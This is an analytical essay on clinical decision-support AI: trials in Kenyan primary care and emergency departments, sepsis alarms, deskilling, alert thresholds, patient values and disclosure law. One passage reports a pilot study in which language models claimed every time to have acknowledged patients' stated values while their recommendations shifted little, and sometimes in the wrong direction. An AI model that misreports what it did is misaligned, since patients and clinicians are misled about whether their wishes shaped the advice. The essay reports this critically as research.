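*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reported a randomized trial of AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. They randomly gave 52 officers the tool, while the other 51 worked in the same record system with it switched off. Research assistants, who did not know which group a patient belonged to, telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted.

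Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with either a large reduction or a small increase in the odds.

The two figures can easily point in opposite directions when the groups are spread unevenly over clinics. In an invented example, there are only two clinics, A and B, and A's patients are sicker.

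| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 failures in 1,000 patients (0.8%) | 30 failures in 3,000 patients (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 patients (2.45%) | 70 failures in 4,000 patients (1.75%) |

The tool helps in both clinics but looks harmful in the bottom row, because most patients in the tool group went to the clinic where more treatments fail with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic.

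The Kenyan groups were uneven in this way. The researchers randomized clinical officers, about six per clinic, rather than patients. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinical officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, but their model adjusts for clinic and for the individual clinical officer, and either adjustment could produce it. A few clinical officers with many failures would shift the raw count as easily as a difficult clinic would. The estimates for individual clinics favored the tool in 14 of 16, which fits this explanation. This support is weaker than it seems, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the estimates are not independent.

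The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it does not show that the tool worked. In absolute terms, it corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. NPR described the result as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader could easily conclude that fewer treatments failed in the tool's group, but that group had eight more failures.

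Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, which was a lot to hope for. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. He calls the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, where his co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many complaints in primary care clear up by themselves. If a patient will recover whatever the clinician decides, a disagreement with the tool doesn't affect the outcome.

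The tool did improve the notes. The panel read the records of 2,000 visits without knowing which group they came from, and the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But Agweyu and colleagues found no such improvement when they counted particular decisions, such as correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons were small (there were only 315 patients with fever), so the study may have missed a real benefit. A possible explanation less favorable to the tool is that the model and the panel both assessed the notes. A clinical officer who learns to write what the model checks for will tend to get better ratings from other readers, even if she treats the patient as before.

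### A thousand red alerts

The trial's most useful evidence on disagreement comes from a separate review of 1,000 red alerts. For each alert, the panel rated the advice, recorded whether the clinical officer had followed it, and judged whether the officer's response was clinically justified.

The panel rated 49.4 percent of the alerts definitely safe and appropriate and another 42.4 percent mostly so. Clinical officers fully followed 19.5 percent of the alerts, partly followed 57.3 percent and did not follow 23.2 percent. The panel found only 28.4 percent of these responses justified. These ratings do not necessarily mean that the machine was right nine times out of ten and that the clinical officers mishandled its alerts seven times out of ten.

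The paper's flow diagram allows a closer look. Its counts, matched to the published totals, give the following picture.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
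| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Responses judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

Clinical officers could sometimes tell good advice from bad. They rejected 17 of the 42 alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate (40 percent) and 206 of the 918 that it considered safe (22 percent). But they fully followed about a fifth of each kind. Nine clinical officers carried out bad advice in full, the error that the experiments with planted mistakes were designed to catch. With only 42 bad alerts, these percentages are rough. Still, clinical officers at Penda far more often received sound advice and did not act on all of it.

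In the last row of the table, the panel approved 92 percent of the responses that followed the alert fully, 15 percent of those that followed it partly and 8 percent of those that did not follow it. It approved 180 responses that followed the alert fully, which is also the number of fully followed alerts it had rated safe (130 plus 50). The diagram does not trace single alerts through both steps, so the match could be a coincidence. But the panel seems to have called a response "justified" mostly when the advice was good and the clinical officer followed all of it. If so, the figure of 71.6 percent unjustified adds little to the rest of the table and should not count as an independent finding that clinicians reason badly.

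Another reason not to treat the verdict as proof is that the panel judged from the record, which may not include a clinical officer's reason for ignoring an alert. The patient may have refused the test, or the drug may have been out of stock. Clinical officers in the earlier study complained that even a written reason sometimes did not help. One said the tool flagged injections red after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep any medicine down. Another said a single immediate dose triggered a red alert for incomplete treatment. The panel could presumably recognize some of these cases from the record.

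The panel members could also see the model's advice when they judged the clinical officer. They may have favoured it, as physicians in the simulated-case experiments did. A stricter review would ask one group of physicians what they would have done with the patient before showing them the alert.

Advice can be "safe and appropriate" without mattering much. Njeri told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the rest were less helpful but seldom wrong. Her estimate and the panel's 92 percent can both be right. For a child with a cold, a suggestion to record the breathing rate again is safe and appropriate, but a clinical officer with a full waiting room might sensibly skip it. The panel did not rate how much each piece of advice mattered, so its ratings cannot be used to work out how much harm came from ignoring alerts. Treatment failed in only about 2 percent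 of the trial's patients overall, which suggests that most ignored advice had no visible consequence within two weeks.

Clinicians often ignore alarms because most are false, which is reasonable. The review shows that this excuse does not fit Penda, where six experienced local physicians judged that most red alerts had a sensible basis. However, the review covered only red alerts, so it can't show how often the model stayed green while a clinical officer made a mistake.

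### How Penda got clinicians to respond

The earlier study offers some evidence on that last point. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025, again with about half the clinicians using the tool. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study and OpenAI funded it, which is a reason for some caution, though Korom and colleagues are open about what went wrong.

A group of 108 physicians rated a sample of visits without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They found a treatment error in 68.1 percent of visits when the final color for treatment was red, in 54.0 percent when it was yellow, and in 33.6 percent even when it was green. The colors did not predict errors in the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30 percent whichever color came last. The physicians' agreement with each other on whether a visit contained an error was only a little better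 than chance (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When physicians disagree with each other this often, a clinician who disagrees with the machine has not necessarily made a mistake.

AI Consult ran in the background for the clinicians who could not see its alerts, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received and compare how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda called this the "left in red" rate. In the first weeks, it was between 35 and 40 percent in both groups, and only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts.

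Some of the reasons were mundane. The system had become slow because so many clinicians were using it at once, and a reply is not much use after the decision has been made. Some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had left the room, so the patient was already at the pharmacy when an alert appeared. While testing the design, Penda had also noticed that clinicians found it uncomfortable to change a plan because of an alert once they had told the patient about it.

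Penda made the software faster. It then coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit, appointed colleagues in each clinic to encourage them, and told each clinician her left-in-red rate and how she ranked among her peers. The rate fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 percent among those without it. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the main period, they made 12.7 percent fewer. The reduction in diagnostic errors grew from 6.4 to 16.0 percent.

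Korom and colleagues credit the encouragement. It probably helped, but the faster software, the revised prompts and practice with the tool came at about the same time, and the study cannot separate their effects. The left-in-red rate also has a weakness as a target, because a clinician can turn a red alert green by changing what she writes. The physicians' ratings are some protection against this, but they also depended on the notes.

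The encouragement also complicates both studies' statement that clinicians kept their autonomy. Nobody forced them to follow an alert, but a clinician whose employer counts her unresolved alerts and tells her that she is in the bottom tenth is under some pressure to agree with the machine, even when her own judgment is right. For the later trial, Agweyu and colleagues report that nobody introduced extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why so much advice went unheeded. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the clinical officers without the tool had presumably used it before. Anything they had learned from it would have made the two groups more alike.

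Patients also influenced these disagreements indirectly. Korom and colleagues found that patients were less likely to look for care elsewhere when the clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines (7.9 percent) than when all the medicines were appropriate (12.3 percent). They took this as a sign that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they came for. If a clinician deletes an antibiotic because of a red alert, the clinician, not the software, may have to face a disappointed parent.

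Two deaths in the earlier study led to a safety review. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. The model, running in the background, had produced several red alerts for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have the tool. The model had recommended oxygen and another check of the breathing, but red alerts did not appear reliably that early in the rollout, and it is unclear whether the clinician ever saw them. The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable. We cannot say that either clinician weighed the machine's advice and rejected it.

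### Emergency departments and sepsis alarms

At Penda, clinicians received the advice without asking for it. When clinicians have to open the program themselves, they may never see advice they would disagree with. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a Nature Medicine study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Over four weeks, the researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the system and one without. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study. Patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units.

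Each additional hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the program by 28 percent. If the effect is constant, a physician who opens it for half her patients at the start of a shift will open it for about 21 percent after four hours and 7 percent after eight. Yesil blames fatigue, which is a plausible explanation for the decline within a shift, though late hours may also be more crowded. Fatigue explains the decline from week to week less well, because shifts do not get longer over a month. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or the physicians found that they seldom learned anything new from the program. They opened it much more readily when the case involved a radiology consultation, which suggests that they were choosing when to use it and had not simply given up on it.

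A second opinion is most desirable when the clinician is tired. A system that waits to be asked will play no part in many decisions made at the end of a night shift, and an evaluation that counts only the system's answers will not show this.

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* reports a more successful hospital pilot. Of 28 senior physicians who received a language model inside the patient record, 18 used it daily for a month and 5 stopped using it after trying it. For most of that month, the model only retrieved information from the patient's documents. This saved the physicians from searching the documents themselves and rarely gave them anything to disagree with, which may be why most of them kept using it. A month is short, and the pilot did not measure patient outcomes.

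Sepsis alarms pose a different problem because the clinicians who ignore them may be right. Sánchez describes a sepsis model already in use in hospitals that did poorly when outside researchers tested it, with an area under the curve of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. For comparison, *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, found values from 0.72 to 0.90 for one popular type of model across various emergency tasks.

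In more than a third of such pairs, then, the sepsis model ranked the patients in the wrong order. A nurse who had learned to distrust its alarms would have been right, but she would have had trouble proving it. She can tell at the bedside that one alarm is false, because the patient is sitting up and eating lunch, but showing that the model ranks patients badly across the whole hospital takes hundreds of cases and somebody to count them. Sánchez notes that routine use had not revealed the model's poor calibration (the match between predicted and actual risk). A hospital that recorded only how often staff overrode the alarm might have concluded that the staff needed more training.

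The reverse happened at Penda, where most red alerts were sensible but clinicians still left many of them unresolved. In both places an observer would see clinicians close alerts and carry on, so the override rate alone doesn't show whether the alerts were sensible. To find out, a manager has to review the alerts themselves, as the Kenyan panel did.

### What months of use do to skill

A clinician can override a wrong recommendation only if she could have done the work without it. If long use of a system weakens that ability, she will become worse at disagreeing with it, even if she is still willing to.

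The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy clinics in Poland. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. According to Sánchez, the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

This single before-and-after study provides weaker evidence that the doctors lost skill than a randomized trial would. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, for example if doctors kept the software for the patients they were most worried about. Workload or staffing may also have changed. Sánchez therefore treats the finding as a signal that needs testing. Even if the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may still have known how to recognize an adenoma but grown used to a marker on the screen and searched less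 actively when there was none. That habit would harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it might be much easier to reverse.

One can ask whether such a loss would outweigh the benefit of the software. In the trial of 685 colonoscopies mentioned earlier, the software raised detection by 14.4 points. In another trial that Sánchez describes, with 1,058 patients, it raised detection from 20.3 to 29.1 percent, or 8.8 points. Suppose that doctors gain one of these amounts whenever the software is on and lose 6 points whenever it is off. If *s* is the share of colonoscopies with the software on, the clinic finds more adenomas overall when

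gain × *s* > 6 × (1 − *s*).

A clinic finds more adenomas overall once the software runs in more than about 29 percent of colonoscopies, assuming the larger gain, or about 41 percent, assuming the smaller one. A clinic that uses it nearly all the time would therefore benefit even if the Polish figures reflect a real loss of skill. Patients would be worse off if their doctor had to work without it, because the system was down or she had moved to a hospital that could not afford it. This estimate is rough, since the numbers come from different countries and count every adenoma equally. The extra growths found in the larger-gain trial were mostly small, and nobody knows whether the ones missed in Poland were small too.

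At Penda, by contrast, clinicians may have become more skilled. Korom and colleagues looked at the first alert of each visit, which reflects what the clinician wrote before seeing any advice on that point. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which a first alert was red fell from 45 to 35 percent over the study. Among those without the tool, the share stayed between 45 and 50 percent. Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool was teaching clinicians to avoid common mistakes, and several clinicians described it as a way to learn.

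The improvement may partly reflect longer notes. By the end, clinicians with the tool were writing about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, and a model that reads notes will find fewer gaps in longer ones. Korom and colleagues saw the same decline when they looked only at treatment, which makes it less likely that longer histories account for all of it. But the clinicians still had the tool and knew that it was about to check them. Nobody measured what they did with it switched off, as the Polish study did with its doctors. Among the Penda clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the rate got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped paying attention.

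If both findings are real, the timing of the advice may explain the difference. Colonoscopy software marks a spot while the doctor is still looking for it, so she can rely on it for part of the search. AI Consult responds after the clinician has written down her own answer and explains why that answer may be wrong, which is closer to what a good teacher does. No study has directly compared the two arrangements in the same clinicians, and Agweyu and colleagues call for research into which designs build skill and which erode it. A hospital could start by switching its system off on randomly chosen days and recording how its clinicians manage, if it were willing to give some patients less help on those days.

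## Who else shapes the decision?

Developers and hospitals make many choices that shape a clinical decision before the patient arrives. When a clinical officer in Nairobi closed a red alert, she was reacting to choices that other people had made months earlier, such as what counted as a serious problem and how hard the alert would be to ignore. Patients may also influence the decision if someone asks for their views.

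### Before the patient arrives

Developers choose the data a system learns from. *Computer knows best?* (McDougall, 2019) examines IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that ranked cancer treatments. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York hospital, trained the program and picked literature to support its options. Hospitals elsewhere could adapt it to local guidelines and available drugs, but a doctor who accepted its top-ranked treatment was still partly accepting the New York oncologists' view of good treatment.

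Developers also choose what to predict. They can train a sepsis model to predict a recorded diagnosis, a transfer to intensive care or death, and the model will flag different patients depending on the target. Transfers, for example, depend partly on whether a bed was free. Developers then decide what counts as success. A model that ranks patients well by risk may still alert clinicians too late to help them.

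Most prediction models produce a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to trigger an alert. Suppose 50 of 1,000 ward patients have sepsis, and the hospital can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| All alerts | 135 | 49 |
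| Patients with sepsis missed | 10 | 20 |

The lower threshold catches 10 more patients but raises 76 more false alarms, or 7.6 for each extra patient. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how to trade missed patients against false alarms before any clinician looks at the screen. The lower threshold makes sense if missing one case of sepsis is worse than 7.6 false alarms. That is easy to judge if a false alarm takes a nurse two minutes at the bedside, but harder if every alert leads to antibiotics.

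The choice also depends on how staff react to frequent alarms. If they act on nine in ten alerts at the higher threshold but only six in ten at the lower one, and respond equally to correct and false alerts, they will act on 27 of 30 correct alerts at the higher threshold and 24 of 40 at the lower. The lower threshold would then help fewer patients. It would help more only if staff responded to its alerts at more than three-quarters of the rate at which they respond to alerts at the higher threshold.

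A hospital that keeps the developer's threshold is making a choice, perhaps without noticing. A threshold that suits one ward may not suit another. On a ward where only 10 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, the lower threshold would produce 107 alerts, of which 8 would be correct, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

Hospitals also decide who sees an alert and which options appear on the screen next. A nurse can check the patient at once but may not be able to prescribe, while a doctor who can prescribe may be on another floor. If the alert opens an order form with antibiotics already ticked, the doctor has to do something to avoid prescribing them.

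Some hospitals might require staff to give a reason for ignoring an alert. If typing a reason takes half a minute, staff would spend about 48 minutes on the 95 false alarms, and agreeing with the machine would be quicker than dismissing its alerts. But the hospital would learn from the reasons where its system goes wrong, and the Kenyan reviewers would have benefited from more of them. A hospital could ask for a reason on a random tenth of dismissed alerts and get much of the information with a tenth of the typing.

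### Whose idea of a good result?

Watson for Oncology sorted treatments into green, amber and red and ranked them by disease-free survival. McDougall argues that such a ranking contains the value judgment that treatment should aim to maximize lifespan. But disease-free survival measures how long a patient lives without the cancer returning, and a treatment can extend that time without extending her life. The system's built-in aim may therefore have been even further from what some patients want.

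Suppose treatment A gives a patient 24 months with severe side effects and treatment B gives her 18 months with mild ones. A system that ranks treatments by survival puts A first. But if she values a month on A at 0.6 of a month in good health and a month on B at 0.9, A is worth 14.4 healthy months to her and B is worth 16.2, so B should come first. Another patient with the same medical evidence, who hopes to meet a grandchild due in 20 months, might choose A regardless of the side effects.

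McDougall objects that a ranking like this does not reflect the individual patient's values, and that it encourages doctor and patient to think the computer has worked out the right answer. They can still discuss the patient's wishes afterwards, but by then they are reacting to a list with A at the top. McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems, in which the patient's values drive the ranking from the start.

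In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci replies that McDougall judges a whole technology by one version of one product. He thinks machine learning is particularly well placed to take patients' values into account, and certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. He also argues that Watson supplies evidence-based advice, while the doctor and patient make the decision. He adds that doctors' own advice has always carried the risk of undue pressure on patients.

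That last point is fair, but separating advice from decisions protects patients less than Di Nucci suggests. The experiments with planted errors showed that advice changes what clinicians decide, even when nobody has delegated the decision. His conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his praise of machine learning, because he worries that adding the patient's point of view could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

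A system could reduce that problem by showing the evidence and the patient's weights separately. In the example, the doctor would see 24 and 18 months in one column and 0.6 and 0.9 in the next, and could change the weights in front of the patient. The weights are hard to get, because few people know how much a month of nausea would matter to them until they have had one.

Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest judging ranking systems by the test researchers already use for patient decision aids, which help people compare treatments. The test is whether patients' choices match what they say matters to them, so it would show whether a ranking system pulls patients away from their own values.

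### Do language models listen?

A patient can tell a language model what she wants in ordinary words, so Di Nucci's optimism should be easiest to confirm here. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added statements of patient values, such as a preference for quality over length of life, to two patient cases and gave them to four models. The models reported every time that they had acknowledged the patient's values. Their ratings of how aggressive the recommended treatment was shifted by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. Basu describes this as 3 to 7 percent of the largest possible shift, but the largest possible shift is four points, so the correct range is about 13 to 27 percent.

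A small shift may be reasonable, since one of the two patients had chest discomfort and some tests may be sensible for him whatever he prefers. A bigger concern is that some models did not reliably shift in the direction the patient's statement implied. DeepSeek-R1 did so in every comparison, but Gemini 3 Pro did so in only 62.5 percent. The study is a pilot with two cases and relies on the models' self-ratings, so it can't rank the products. It does show that a sentence like "I have considered your wishes" is poor evidence that the wishes made a difference.

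In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied the values that models bring to medical decisions. They assembled 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They labeled each option by whether it promoted or violated four values: patient autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. Twenty-five US physicians chose once in each case, and 12 models chose ten times in each. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each physician or model gave to each value.

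Eight of the models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy between 6.1 and 12.8 percent of the total weight, compared with 43.7 percent for the physicians as a group. These percentages depend heavily on how the options were labeled. When other physicians relabeled them, only half of the models kept the same top value, although three of the four outliers remained the furthest from the physicians. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.2, partly funded the study.

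The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 percent of them chose the same option. Most models gave nearly the same answer every time, even in the cases that divided the physicians. A patient who dislikes one doctor's leanings can ask for a second opinion. But if her hospital has installed a single model, the second doctor may see the same recommendation. The hospital's choice of product can spread one set of priorities across thousands of patients, even when those priorities would be unremarkable in a single doctor.

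### Patients as "fellow workers"

In these proposals, the patient supplies values, and the doctor and machine do the medical reasoning. Salloch and Eriksen, in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, want patients to help interpret the machine's output as well. They call such patients "fellow workers", a phrase from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which reasoning means offering claims that others can question and taking their claims seriously in return. A patient in this role makes claims about her case that may be true or false, and also says what she would like.

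One example is software that predicts whether a patient will misuse opioids. A doctor who trusts a high score may refuse painkillers to someone in real pain. The patient may know why the score is misleading. Perhaps two surgeons prescribed her opioids for injuries from the same accident. She can point this out without understanding algorithms, but the doctor has to treat what she says as evidence.

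Salloch and Eriksen also hope that patients' questions will reduce automation bias, because a doctor who has to explain why she agrees with the machine may check her own reasons first. They cite evidence that earlier attempts to make users more accountable did little against automation bias, but they argue that a conversation with a patient exerts a different and more dynamic kind of pressure. This is plausible but untested. A doctor can also repeat the machine's reasons without checking them, and because language models write fluently, the patient may hear a convincing explanation even when the recommendation is bad.

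An unconscious patient cannot question anything. Her relatives may know that she was confused yesterday or is allergic to penicillin, but they cannot say how she feels now. Salloch and Eriksen accept that the demands of co-reasoning vary with the situation, and they support institutional bodies in which patient groups help decide whether and how a hospital uses such tools. Patients could therefore have a say in the sepsis threshold well before any of them is unconscious. This is probably the best the proposal can offer her, although a vote on hospital policy cannot establish what she herself would want.

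A team that sees five or six patients an hour cannot discuss every output at length, but the clinician can still take a few seconds to ask the patient, "Does this fit with what you have noticed?" The answer may reveal that the medication list is out of date.

The hardest case is a patient who is awake and has time but cannot judge the output. Salloch and Eriksen say she needs no medical expertise, since asking questions and testing her own understanding already help. But *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care* notes that low health literacy can reduce patients' confidence and their willingness to take part. Quiet patients would then be less protected from the machine's mistakes than confident ones. Salloch and Eriksen insist that co-reasoning does not make patients accountable for the outcome, which removes one unfair burden, but the clinician still has to draw out patients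 who stay silent.

### What patients want to know and decide

Most patients want to know when AI plays a part in their care. In the survey *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 62.7 percent of 2,021 US adults said it was "very true" that notification was important to them, and 4.8 percent said it was not important. *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) found the same wish among members of patient advisory councils. Their average agreement on a five-point scale was 4.48 for informing all patients, 3.33 for letting them opt out and 1.38 for giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions. The study had only 21 respondents, nearly all white and most with degrees, and people who join such councils probably care more than most about being informed.

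Some patients see no point in being told that their physician used AI. A man quoted in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said that he does not ask a plumber which tools he uses. Another patient in the same study wanted to know because AI would have influenced the physician's opinion. The evidence on automation bias supports the second patient, since AI can influence a physician's judgment in a way that tools do not usually influence a plumber's.

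Whether patients should also have to agree is less settled. A member of the public interviewed for *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought that people should have a choice while a tool is still being tested, but not once it has been shown to work. Stein and colleagues propose three levels. For low-risk systems, a general notice is enough. For intermediate ones, such as software that records the consultation and drafts the notes, the clinician asks for the patient's assent. For high-risk systems, the clinician explains the risks, benefits and alternatives, then obtains consent. A system moves up a level if clinicians are prone to follow it uncritically, because they may then not really be overseeing it. This is sensible, but a hospital would have to find out how often its own staff defer to the software.

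Stein and colleagues also conclude that a clinician who overrides a recommendation need not tell the patient, because patients expect clinicians to settle such conflicts, as when a scan and a blood test disagree. That seems right for routine cases. But US patients can increasingly read their own records, and a patient who discovers a high risk score after being sent home may wish the doctor had mentioned it.

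Telling patients that AI contributed to a recommendation may make them less willing to trust it. Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, showed 1,185 US adults recommendations from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator and a doctor with AI. Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds that they would follow the recommendation were 16 percent lower with AI than with the calculator. Some of the distrust may be a reaction to the survey's description of the tools, which said that calculators can easily explain their predictions and that AI cannot always do so. By contrast, most patients in the studies covered by *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* preferred a physician with AI to either alone.

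Patients may also insist less on a human if the machine is good enough. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, respondents chose between hypothetical medical visits. A clinician's presence made them 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, while being told that the AI outperformed a specialist made them 32.5 points more likely.

### What the law makes clinicians disclose

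Since January 2025, a California law (AB 3030) has required clinics and hospitals to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt. Texas goes further, requiring practitioners since September 2025 to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. A second Texas law extended this requirement in January 2026 to AI used in treatment and other health services. In an emergency, providers can disclose this later.

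California's exemption is based on the assumption that once a clinician has reviewed a message, the patient no longer needs to know that AI was involved. If clinicians tend to accept what the software has written, the patient may be reading the software's conclusions without being told. Neither state's disclosure rules give patients a right to refuse the AI.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and it entitles people to information about the logic behind them. Ordinary decision support mostly falls outside these rules because a clinician makes the final choice. The EU's AI Act also requires that people be informed when certain high-risk systems help make decisions about them. These systems include those used for emergency triage but not most diagnostic software, which the Act regulates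 as medical devices.

Physicians in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* feared that mandatory disclosure would overwhelm patients and add to their own paperwork. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also seek permission for each type of suture. Stein and colleagues reply that AI tools differ from ordinary ones because they usually prompt an action and reach the clinician unrequested. A notice on a hospital's website would address the physicians' worry about time, but patients would learn little from it about whether a machine had influenced their own diagnosis.

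### The patient's own chatbot

Patients can also bring a machine into the decision without telling the clinician. *Rethinking Health Agents* (Chung, Xu and Pollack, 2026) describes a fictional 16-year-old, Alex, whose kidney disease requires a low-salt diet. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but the plans don't account for the family's budget, their usual food or Alex's school day. By the next appointment, he is often not following the diet, and the clinician has never seen the chatbot's advice. A kidney specialist and a dietitian checked that the story was realistic, but an invented case cannot show how often this happens or whether such advice does more harm than good.

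Chung and colleagues suggest replacing separate chatbots with one system that patient, parent and clinician can see. It would record meals, show where the diet is hardest to follow and set out the trade-offs for discussion. But a teenager who hides his potato chips from his parents has little reason to report them in a system that his parents and doctor can see. A clinician could start more simply by asking whether the family has consulted a chatbot and what answers they got.

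If the chatbot and the hospital's system agree, doctor and patient may both feel reassured. But the two products may run on the same model, and Chandak and colleagues found that most models nearly always repeat their own choices. If the products share a model, their agreement would add little evidence that the choice is right.

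## On what grounds may a clinician follow or overrule the system?

A 75-year-old patient comes to the emergency department short of breath, with mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in the lungs. Blood thinners are the standard treatment, but this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut, and guidelines don't settle what to do about a small clot in someone who bleeds easily. The hospital's decision-support system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr. Parker, an experienced clinician, would rather give none and watch the patient closely. The patient is stable, has had bad experiences with blood thinners and worries about bleeding.

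Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, invented the system and the case to test rules that philosophers have proposed for such conflicts. They assume that the system performs about as well as human clinicians and that the hospital has used it for more than five years. The EU's AI Act and guidelines from the World Health Organization and the AMA all call for a human to be able to override the machine, but as Pozzi and colleagues point out, they leave Dr. Parker to work out when she should.

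### A good record

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that good evidence of accuracy can be enough to justify following a system. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium steadies mood. They were right to prescribe both because the drugs demonstrably helped patients. On this view, Dr. Parker should ask whether careful studies show that the system works for patients like this one, just as she would for a drug.

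Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position, computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis. For an algorithm, the evidence of reliability includes checks against known results, tests of whether its outputs hold up when conditions change slightly, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and the judgment of experts in the field. A doctor who has this evidence can believe an output without knowing how the algorithm arrived at it.

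Durán and Jongsma do not think that justified belief in the system's output alone entitles her to act. The system may be reliable about clots and still leave open whether this patient should take the drug. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but see this gap between justified belief and justified action as one reason to remain wary.

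*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) raises a different objection. The system's record shows how often it is right in general, but Dr. Parker wants to know whether it is right about her patient. Kempt and Nagel argue that if she defers because of the record, she has picked a side without resolving the disagreement. A reliabilist can reply that the same holds for every blood test and for Dr. Parker's own judgment, which also has an average success rate that she probably doesn't know.

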